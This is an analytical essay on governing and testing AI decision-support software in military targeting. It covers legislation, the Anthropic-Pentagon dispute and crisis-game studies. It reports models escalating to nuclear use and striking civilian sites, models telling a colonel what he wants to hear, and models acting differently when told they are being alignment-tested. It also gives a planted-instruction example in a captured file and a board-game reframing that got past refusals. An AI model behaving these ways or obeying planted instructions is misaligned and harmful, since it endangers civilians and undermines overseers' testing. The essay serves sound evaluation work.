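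In Congress, the two armed services committees took different routes in their drafts of the defence authorisation act for 2027. The House committee approved its bill on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. One provision would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, including planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said this would be a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas with AI it is almost impossible to see how the system reached its answer.

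The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", again without defining those levels. The Pentagon budget request that would expand military AI would also cut by two-thirds the funding of the office responsible for much of the testing.

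The House draft therefore does more to fix the directive's scope, while the Senate draft does more to fix its contents. A headquarters would benefit from both. Negotiators often drop or rewrite committee provisions, so the version to check is the text of the act that the House printed in December 2026, which binds nobody until it becomes law. The Pentagon is also building a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's mission concerns unmanned systems, so it may not take charge of planning software either.

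### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, covers all AI in defence, so it applies to a program that ranks targets as well as to a drone. It is based on five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The directive's broad scope avoids the gap in American policy, but a single policy for both target lists and stock control has to leave a lot to the people who judge how risky each project is.

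NATO's six principles, adopted in 2021, are also broad enough to cover decision support. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Each ally has to turn them into orders for its own forces, so a British officer and an American officer in a coalition headquarters could work from the same ranked list under different national rules. The commander would need to decide in advance which checks apply to everyone.

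Australia issued its own policy in March 2026. Its general approach was already visible in 2019, when it described to other governments a "system of control" for weapons that starts with design and legal review, continues with training and limits on use, and ends with evaluation after an attack. Because such a system does not depend on one person's approval at the end, it is also a useful model for decision support.

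### Meaningful human control as a treaty rule

A group of 42 states has called for meaningful human control over the use of force. Supporters of a treaty usually propose banning autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and limiting the others by kind of target, area, duration and number of attacks.

The United States has preferred the term "judgment" to "control". A commander who lets a system fire at incoming missiles over empty sea has exercised judgment without controlling each shot. American officials accept this, provided the commander knows what the system will do. Advocates of control reply that commanders often do not know, particularly when a system that learns from data meets something new. Their objection has merit, but requiring control of every shot would also rule out defences that have protected ships for decades.

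Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus there, so one military power can block a treaty. Their group of experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, but not to negotiate one, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted for further talks in December 2024, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Neither forum has produced a binding treaty. Both have concentrated on autonomous weapons, so even a successful treaty might not cover an officer who approves a machine's list without reading it.

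### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states that develop or acquire a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether an attacker can direct it at a military target. They judge a type of weapon in its expected use, so a favourable review does not make any particular attack lawful.

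Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software is a means or method of warfare. Those who think it isn't can point out that nobody conducts an Article 36 review of binoculars or maps, although both influence who is attacked. They can also argue that software that recommends a target does not itself injure anyone, and that the commander who acts on the recommendation must still apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

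However, a "method" of warfare is broader than a weapon and can include the way a force chooses what to attack. Suppose a program tends to mistake ambulances for army trucks at dusk. A lawyer who reviews the missile will find nothing wrong, because it hits the coordinates it receives. A lawyer who reviews the attack will see a target that the program has labeled as a truck with high confidence. Unless someone reviews the program itself, no lawyer will examine the error that kills the people in the ambulance. This is a good reason for the mandatory reviews that Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend.

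A headquarters can commission a review voluntarily, without waiting for the lawyers to agree. A review would make sense for any software that nominates targets, ranks them, matches weapons to them or estimates civilian harm. A word processor would not need one, even if staff used it to type the order. The reviewers would need error rates for each kind of object and condition, and evidence of how officers use the software's results.

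### Anthropic and the Pentagon

All these rules rest on the assumption that governments set the limits, but in 2026 Anthropic, a supplier, tried to set two of its own. It had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

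The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the restrictions reflected what Claude could do reliably. He said that the developer knew how the model could fail, that a mistake by an autonomous weapon could be grave, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with information about citizens. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When the two met on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

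Anthropic refused. The President told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons. He cited the refusal, the company's ability to alter the model and its safeguards, and an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Michael concluded that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

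The Pentagon's general argument is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander cannot rely on a tool that its maker might withdraw during a battle. But a contractual restriction that the customer knows about from the start is different from a supplier's ability to turn the tool off. Much of the litigation is about which of these Anthropic had.

Two courts have ruled, under different laws:

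| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply chain risk | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It had no access to the deployed model and could not enforce its terms technically | It shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version |
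| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company for public criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |

The two courts' technical findings are compatible. Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude already running on a classified network, but it determines how the next version will behave, and the appeals court observed that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The courts contradict each other on the government's motives. The appeals court held that a supplier's good intentions are irrelevant if it can manipulate a product to deny its use. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court's definition could reach ordinary licensing terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's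 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Both rulings stand for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

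Neither court has said that a supplier may dictate how the military uses AI, and the California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors. A supplier's limits therefore last only until the customer finds another supplier. The state's limits can bind every supplier, but "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law is specific, and the law on decision support is mostly not specific. Anthropic's two restrictions would also have done little about the officer who approves a ranked list without reading it, because a person is still approving each strike.

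Contracts also do not describe all of a model's limits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version rather than the government one. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, but a headquarters cannot learn from such a clause which requests a model already refuses. It needs to discover those refusals before an operation.

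### Whether to write more rules

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would keep logs and readable records of the system's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare. Their memo also recommends research on reliability and security, common standards for buying these systems, and training in how they fail.

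Naming an accountable person takes little effort and would help any later investigation. Reviewing every target at every stage takes much more time. At ten minutes for each of the American cycle's six phases, each target would take an hour. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so if software proposed them all, review would take 340 hours a day, or 43 officers working eight-hour shifts. The first day, with 1,000 targets, would have required 125 officers. A force could provide these officers, but only if it planned for them. If it adopted the rule without the extra staff, officers would probably click through six screens per target without proper review, as they now do with one.

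Opponents of new rules have other arguments too. The administration blames earlier "undue bureaucracy" for slow adoption and for dependence on single vendors. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the systems improve. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes tightening the existing definitions instead of starting again. Horowitz is not very worried about the coming revision of the directive he once oversaw, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He would still like Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

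Trust in military self-interest is more justified for weapons than for target lists. A unit has reason to complain when its missile misses, but everyone in a headquarters may think a target list is good when it includes a school, and the people who discover the mistake don't buy the software. Rounds's objection applies mainly to rules about particular techniques. Duties to name who decided, keep the evidence they saw and test the software before use do not go out of date when a new model arrives.

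Deciding which software such a rule should cover is the harder problem. A weather forecast or a fuel spreadsheet can "materially influence" a decision to attack. If every such program needed a legal review and a senior signature, staffs would wait months for harmless tools or use them without approval. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes targets or ways to attack them, or estimates civilian deaths, and leave the rest to ordinary checks. It would still not cover a summary that omits an important fact at the start of planning, so commanders would have to guard against that by other means.

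## Testing how the AI behaves before giving it a role

Policy may require a headquarters to test its software, but the testers still have to work out what could go wrong. How well a system analyzes data is a poor guide to this. Developers can use right answers to train and score software that looks for launchers in satellite images, because each image either contains one or doesn't. Whether to fire on a launcher beside a village depends on how much weight each consideration deserves, and nobody can look up how much weight a model has learned to give each one.

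*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives an example of good analysis followed by an alarming decision. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and write out their reasoning before each move. In one game, Anthropic's Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation." An officer who read only that assessment would have found it sensible, but on the same turn Claude threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

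### The same case, a different answer

A language model writes by calculating how probable each possible next piece of text is and picking one, partly at random. A different pick early on can lead to a different recommendation. Suppose a staff asks whether to shell a bridge that refugees also use, and the model recommends waiting. Someone asks again later, and it recommends firing, although nothing about the bridge has changed. A staff that asks only once won't see that the recommendation can vary.

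*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIS and Scale AI, measured how often AI models give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, a state has to decide how far to escalate a crisis, with options from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers varied which state was deciding and asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Google's Gemini gave five matching answers 72% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 25% of the time.

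Consistency alone doesn't make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises, but it also chose nuclear use most often, though in fewer than 2% of its answers. Engineers can reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but the model would then repeat a bad answer as reliably as a good one.

A prompt's wording can affect a model's advice as much as chance does. Touchent (2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*) gave nine models the same imaginary conflict in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. Each model advised a state that could destroy a rival with no risk of retaliation. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language, and four did so almost every time.

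A side result should worry a headquarters more. When the state was already winning, Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to do all the reasoning in English. A staff officer in a coalition headquarters might easily add the same instruction to a template so that allies could read the output, with no reason to think it would affect the recommendation.

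### Unfamiliar cases, agreeable answers, wrong goals and false data

Software that learns from examples is most reliable on cases like those examples. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise missile launchers from images of deserts, and the army moves to a snowy forest. The detector may label a timber lorry under a tarpaulin as a launcher with 95% confidence. It has to assign each object to one of its existing categories, which may not include "unlike anything in the training data", and in that case analysts can't tell from the confidence figure that the object is unfamiliar.

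Language models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues that found models adjusting their answers to users' beliefs. If a colonel asks for confirmation that an armoured column is withdrawing, the software may turn mixed reports into a tidy case for withdrawal. It might have made an equally tidy case for regrouping if the colonel had asked about that instead. The colonel would take the answer as independent support for a hunch, even though it mostly repeated that hunch.

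A slightly wrong goal is harder to notice when the software pursues it well. If developers score a planning tool on vehicles destroyed per flight, it will send aircraft after trucks on an open road instead of the bridge that carries the enemy's ammunition. The plan will look efficient because it destroys many vehicles per flight. Similarly, a plan can appear to limit civilian harm if the score counts deaths within an hour of the strike but not those that follow when a hospital loses power.

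Finally, the software may reason correctly from false information. An enemy can build inflatable launchers, broadcast fake radio traffic or hide an instruction in a document that it expects a language model to read. For example, a captured logistics file might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to list an ammunition depot as a clinic. A force's own records can also be wrong, as with the faulty historical data that apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab. More capable models may draw better conclusions from good data, but they may still be unable to tell from the data that a record is ten years old.

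### Crisis games, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have studied several of these problems by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games in which one model played all eight nations. On each of 14 turns, a nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

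All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral situation, where nobody had attacked anybody. In some games the escalation score jumped by more than half in one turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict these jumps. In the neutral situation, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. The figure was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The safety training clearly made a difference, but Rivera and colleagues warn that others can undo it fairly easily, which matters to any force that retrains a commercial model for its own use.

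These games had no human players to compare the models with. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then played the same scenario in separate games, 80 for each configuration, with the model simulating a whole team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This count gives increasing arms production the same weight as firing on a ship, so a model with a high score could still differ from the experts on the actions that start wars.

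The experiment also produced an example of a goal going wrong. Players received three priorities from the president: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included these priorities in the briefing than when they left them out. The simulated discussions provided little check, because the imaginary advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the advisers must debate. Describing all the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result.

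Payne's study used newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in longer contests. They played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, so they could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

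Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six of eight, and its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Twelve matches are few, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. The result is still a warning for headquarters that buy AI to decide faster, because they will mostly use it against a deadline, and a model that was restrained in tests without one may not be restrained then.

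Three of the games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the highest. This makes GPT-5.2 look somewhat better, though choosing the second-highest level leaves little room for accidents.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six more recent models with American MBA students in four crisis exercises covering the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second, after the crisis had developed. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. The students were not commanders and their choices were not necessarily right, but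 a staff should not assume that a model whose choices match its officers' early in a crisis will continue to match them later.

### Strikes on civilian sites

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's game to examine moral control rather than escalation, which is a matter of strategic control. Six nations fought an air war over 14 turns, choosing up to three of 30 actions each turn. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power plants and railway stations, and five on civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran the game 30 times with each of three models.

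| Model | Games with a strike on a civilian site | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The benchmark treats a strike on a civilian site as a red line, because it breaks the rule of distinction. Dual-use strikes are a grey zone, since they may be lawful if the attacker has properly weighed the civilian harm. The benchmark also gives every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected deaths for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed most of that increase.

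Civilian strikes varied greatly between models but little when the war was moved from the South China Sea to Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. That seems right within the limits of the benchmark, which has no human baseline and may encourage strikes because they make up half the available actions. The death figures come from three past attacks for each type of target, so they can be used to rank the models but not to predict casualties.

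Even the worst model rarely chose a civilian site on any given move. Each game has 252 actions (six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns), so 3.5 civilian strikes would be about 1.4% of them. If each action carried that risk independently, a tester who looked at 50 actions would have an even chance of seeing no civilian strikes.

### What a game can show about a fielded system

Three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, it chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to crisis scenarios. In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In Touchent's study, it launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario.

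The designs explain much of the difference. The benchmark asked one multiple-choice question at a time. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory. Touchent wrote a prompt that did not mention civilians, made launching the surest way to win and presented the scenario as a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. None of these percentages is a general rate at which GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear weapons, and a model in a headquarters would face different questions from those in the tests.

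Games can still show that a behaviour is possible and what triggers it. If a deadline or a stray instruction changes the answer in a game, a headquarters has good reason to try the same change on its own system. It cannot apply the rates from the game to that system, because the researchers tested models on their own, while a fielded system adds its own instructions, documents, maps and tools, any of which could make it safer or more dangerous. Wood and colleagues also warn that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. A chatbot's tendency to escalate, for example, is not evidence against software that finds launchers in photographs.

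These problems seem to persist in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a study by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 models released after most of those in Rivera's games and found that better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices. The most recent evidence comes from Chupilkin, who asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The question had 32 versions, which varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, and each model answered every version ten times. The average answer was low, at 20.7, but for 17 of the 20 models the chance of success affected the answer more than any other factor, including the number of civilians who would die.

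Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Willingness fell for every model, and the average dropped to 7.3. Civilian deaths became the largest influence for 12 models, mainly because public support and the chance of success now counted for less. This doesn't prove that any model was being deceptive, and real test prompts are rarely this explicit. But if a headquarters' test prompts are recognisable as tests, it may be measuring behaviour that it will not see in an operation.

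Newer models therefore behave differently from older ones, but they still need testing. Each study covers particular versions, and developers have released others since.

### Building the test

The following procedure would suit a corps that wants software to recommend targets for its artillery. Most of the procedure would also work for planning software.

1. List the unacceptable outputs. Examples are recommending a site on the no-strike list, citing a report that does not exist, leaving out a known civilian presence, and treating an old location as current. The descriptions should be precise enough for two graders to agree on whether an output qualifies.
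2. Build the cases from the corps' own mission, using past target folders and exercise records. Run them through the complete system with the prompts that officers will actually use. In some cases the right answer should be to do nothing or to ask for more information.
3. Run every case several times, then reword it. Have different officers phrase the request, change the order of the options, and ask leading questions in both directions, as with the colonel's armoured column.
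4. Add pressure and bad data. Put a ten-minute deadline in the prompt, plant an outdated record, include decoys, cut off one of the sensors and hide an instruction in a captured document.
5. Give the same cases to a human staff with the same information and a realistic amount of time. The graders should not know which answers came from people.
6. Before anyone runs the test, write down the number of runs, the pass mark and what will happen if the system fails.

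The second step needs care because a fixed list of answers can hide what a model would otherwise recommend. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with a "None of the above" option, the models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and 39% of the others. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Testers should also record refusals. A system that declines one request in fifty may be behaving properly, but the staff needs to know about it before a battle.

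Comparing the AI with human officers helps avoid holding it to an unfair standard. Officers also give different answers on different days, and it makes no sense to reject software for a fault that is more common in the people who would do the work instead. The officers should know the subject for the comparison to mean much. Average error rates don't show whether the errors occur in the same cases. Twenty officers who each get 4% of cases wrong will often get different cases wrong, so a colleague may catch the mistake. If all twenty use one model with a 2% error rate, they may all receive the same wrong answer.

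The corps should set the pass mark before testing, because people tend to move it once they have seen the results, especially after spending a lot of money on the system. The mark should depend on how much harm an error could cause. Misspelling a village's name in 2% of outputs is a nuisance, but the corps may decide that it can tolerate no more than one recommendation a month to strike a protected site. That limit determines how many runs the test needs.

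### What 300 clean runs prove

Imagine that the software completes 300 independent runs without a single unacceptable output. This looks like a perfect score, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one run safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. We can look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

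(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 test runs produce no unacceptable recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. At a rate of 1%, if the corps receives 1,000 recommendations a day, as many as 10 could be unacceptable.

| Independent runs, all clean | True rate could still be | Unacceptable outputs at 1,000 recommendations a day |
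|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

To show that the system will recommend striking a protected site no more than once a month, or once in 30,000 recommendations, the corps would need about 90,000 test runs without a single such recommendation. It could generate the runs automatically, but experts could not grade them all by hand. The corps may need another way to block these outputs, such as a separate program that checks every recommendation against the no-strike list.

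Some common shortcuts make the real bound higher than the one in the table. One is to run 30 cases ten times each and count that as 300 runs. If the software answers each case the same way every time, the repeats add nothing and the bound is 9.5%, not 1%. This is why Jensen and colleagues used the scenario, rather than the single answer, as their unit of analysis. Another shortcut is to adjust the software after a failure and retest until it passes. A system with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The corps should therefore use new cases after each change and record every attempt. Graders also miss some unacceptable outputs, and if they notice only half, a clean 300-run test is compatible with a true rate of 2%.

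The most serious weakness is that the bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the software makes unacceptable recommendations for 0.1% of clear images and 10% of smoky ones. The corps runs all 300 tests on clear images and has a 74% chance of a perfect score. It then fights in a burning city, where smoke affects 30% of the images. The overall rate is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3.1%, so the software makes 31 unacceptable recommendations a day instead of the expected maximum of 10. More tests on clear images would have made the staff more confident in the bound without correcting this error.

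Smoke is predictable, and the corps could have included it in its tests. But an enemy will look for whatever the corps left out, and once it finds a decoy that works, it will use it everywhere. No sample of past cases can set an upper limit on how often this will fool the system, so testers need a separate team to try to fool it, and they should report that team's results separately instead of averaging them with the routine cases.

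The most realistic test is to run the software during the operation itself. Before giving it a role, the corps can run it on live data alongside the existing staff, without letting anyone act on its output. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the corps would collect 3,000 real cases in three days, though many would concern the same few targets and so would not be independent. Grading them at five minutes each would take 250 hours.

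## Deciding who or what decides

A headquarters can learn from testing how often its software goes wrong, but somebody still has to settle which decisions the software may make. Authority allocation means assigning each decision, in writing and with limits, to a named role or a machine. "Strike the depot" is too big to assign as a single decision because it contains dozens of smaller ones, such as which images to search, what to call an object in them and when to stop looking. A force may want to automate some of these completely and others not at all.

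Researchers once rated automation on a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's had ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Targeting software has no single place on such a scale, since it may search images by itself and still leave the choice of target to an officer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can mix levels. For an artillery headquarters that hunts missile launchers, the ratings might look like this:

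| Function | What happens | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software searches every satellite image | Nearly full |
| Analysis | Software labels and ranks objects, and analysts accept or reject the labels | High |
| Choice | An officer picks targets from the list | Low |
| Action | After approval, software sends orders to the guns | High |

The phrase "human in the loop" describes only the choice of target. If the officer worries that the list unduly influences her, a second signature on that choice will not help much. It would be better to automate less of the analysis, for example by having analysts search one sector themselves and compare their list with the software's. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and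 the consequences of a wrong decision. Greater reliability therefore does not always justify more automation, because people check reliable tools less.

### Five levels and their effects on people

Annett and Giordano (2026), of the National Defense University, concentrate on those effects in *Losing the Loop*. They describe how people's role changes as a system gains autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | What people must do |
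|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decide directly | Overconfidence in the data | Interpret and validate the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, makes predictions, shapes courses of action | Decide, with some reliance on AI | Options narrow early | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Oversee and intervene | People watch passively | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
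| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Design and authorise beforehand | Responsibility spreads across many people | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action | Escalation, and confusion about who was responsible | Validate before use and set limits in doctrine |

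Most headquarters software belongs at the first two levels, where people formally make the whole decision. Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when people stop engaging, not only when autonomy increases, so these levels are not automatically the safest.

The essays report no experiment that tests the five-level scheme. It also returns to a single scale, even though the launcher software would be at level 1 or 2 for choosing targets and level 4 for deciding where to search. A headquarters can use both schemes by splitting each process into the four functions, then using the five levels to identify how people are likely to fail at each function.

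### Four tests for keeping a decision with people

Neither scheme determines which level is right for a particular decision. To choose a level, a headquarters can ask whether the decision requires weighing values, whether anyone can reverse it, whether a person can check it in the time available, and whether it could escalate the war.

| Decision | Weighs values? | Reversible? | Checkable in time? | Could escalate? | Who or what decides |
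|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which images to search first | A little | Yes | Yes | No | Software |
| Whether an object is a launcher | No | Until someone fires | Usually | No | Software proposes, an analyst confirms |
| Whether to shell a launcher beside a village | Yes | No | Sometimes | Rarely | The commander |
| Whether to intercept a missile one minute from a port | A little | No | No | Rarely | Software, within limits the commander has set |
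| Whether to strike a radar near a neutral country's border | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | A higher headquarters |

A decision depends on values if two officers could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do, as they might about the launcher beside the village.

Staffs are most likely to fake the time test. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer who receives a recommendation from an ally's AI at 2:47 in the morning. The ally's analysts have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has thirty seconds to advise. Nobody can check sixteen hours of work in ninety seconds, so an officer who approves the strike is mostly trusting people they have never met. If a decision fails this test, adding a signature does not make it any more human, but the headquarters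 can find more time, set the conditions for a strike in advance or give up the target.

To judge whether an action could escalate the conflict, the staff should ask how the enemy or a neutral government would interpret it. Decisions about escalation go up the chain of command, and only political leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

A headquarters should not simply add up the answers. People have to set the limits for intercepting a missile beforehand, because a person who cannot decide within a minute will not protect the port. This is true even though an interception is irreversible and impossible to check in time, which might look like two reasons to keep the decision with people.

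### What a casualty estimate can settle

Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is the hardest case for the values test because part of the work looks like arithmetic. Software can forecast deaths in seconds, so letting it also compare the forecast with the target's military value and give the result may seem a small step.

Lawyers who oppose that step have other arguments besides the lack of a common unit for lives and military advantage. A forecast usually covers deaths and damaged buildings, but civilian harm also includes displacement, mental injury and lost livelihoods. If the program has no data on these, it gives them a weight of zero. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded in good faith from the information available, and a formula fitted to earlier strikes may not account for what is different about a new one. Some lawyers add that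 proportionality should be judged last, after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. If the staff see a casualty figure first, they may ask whether it is under the limit instead of whether they could avoid the deaths by striking at night.

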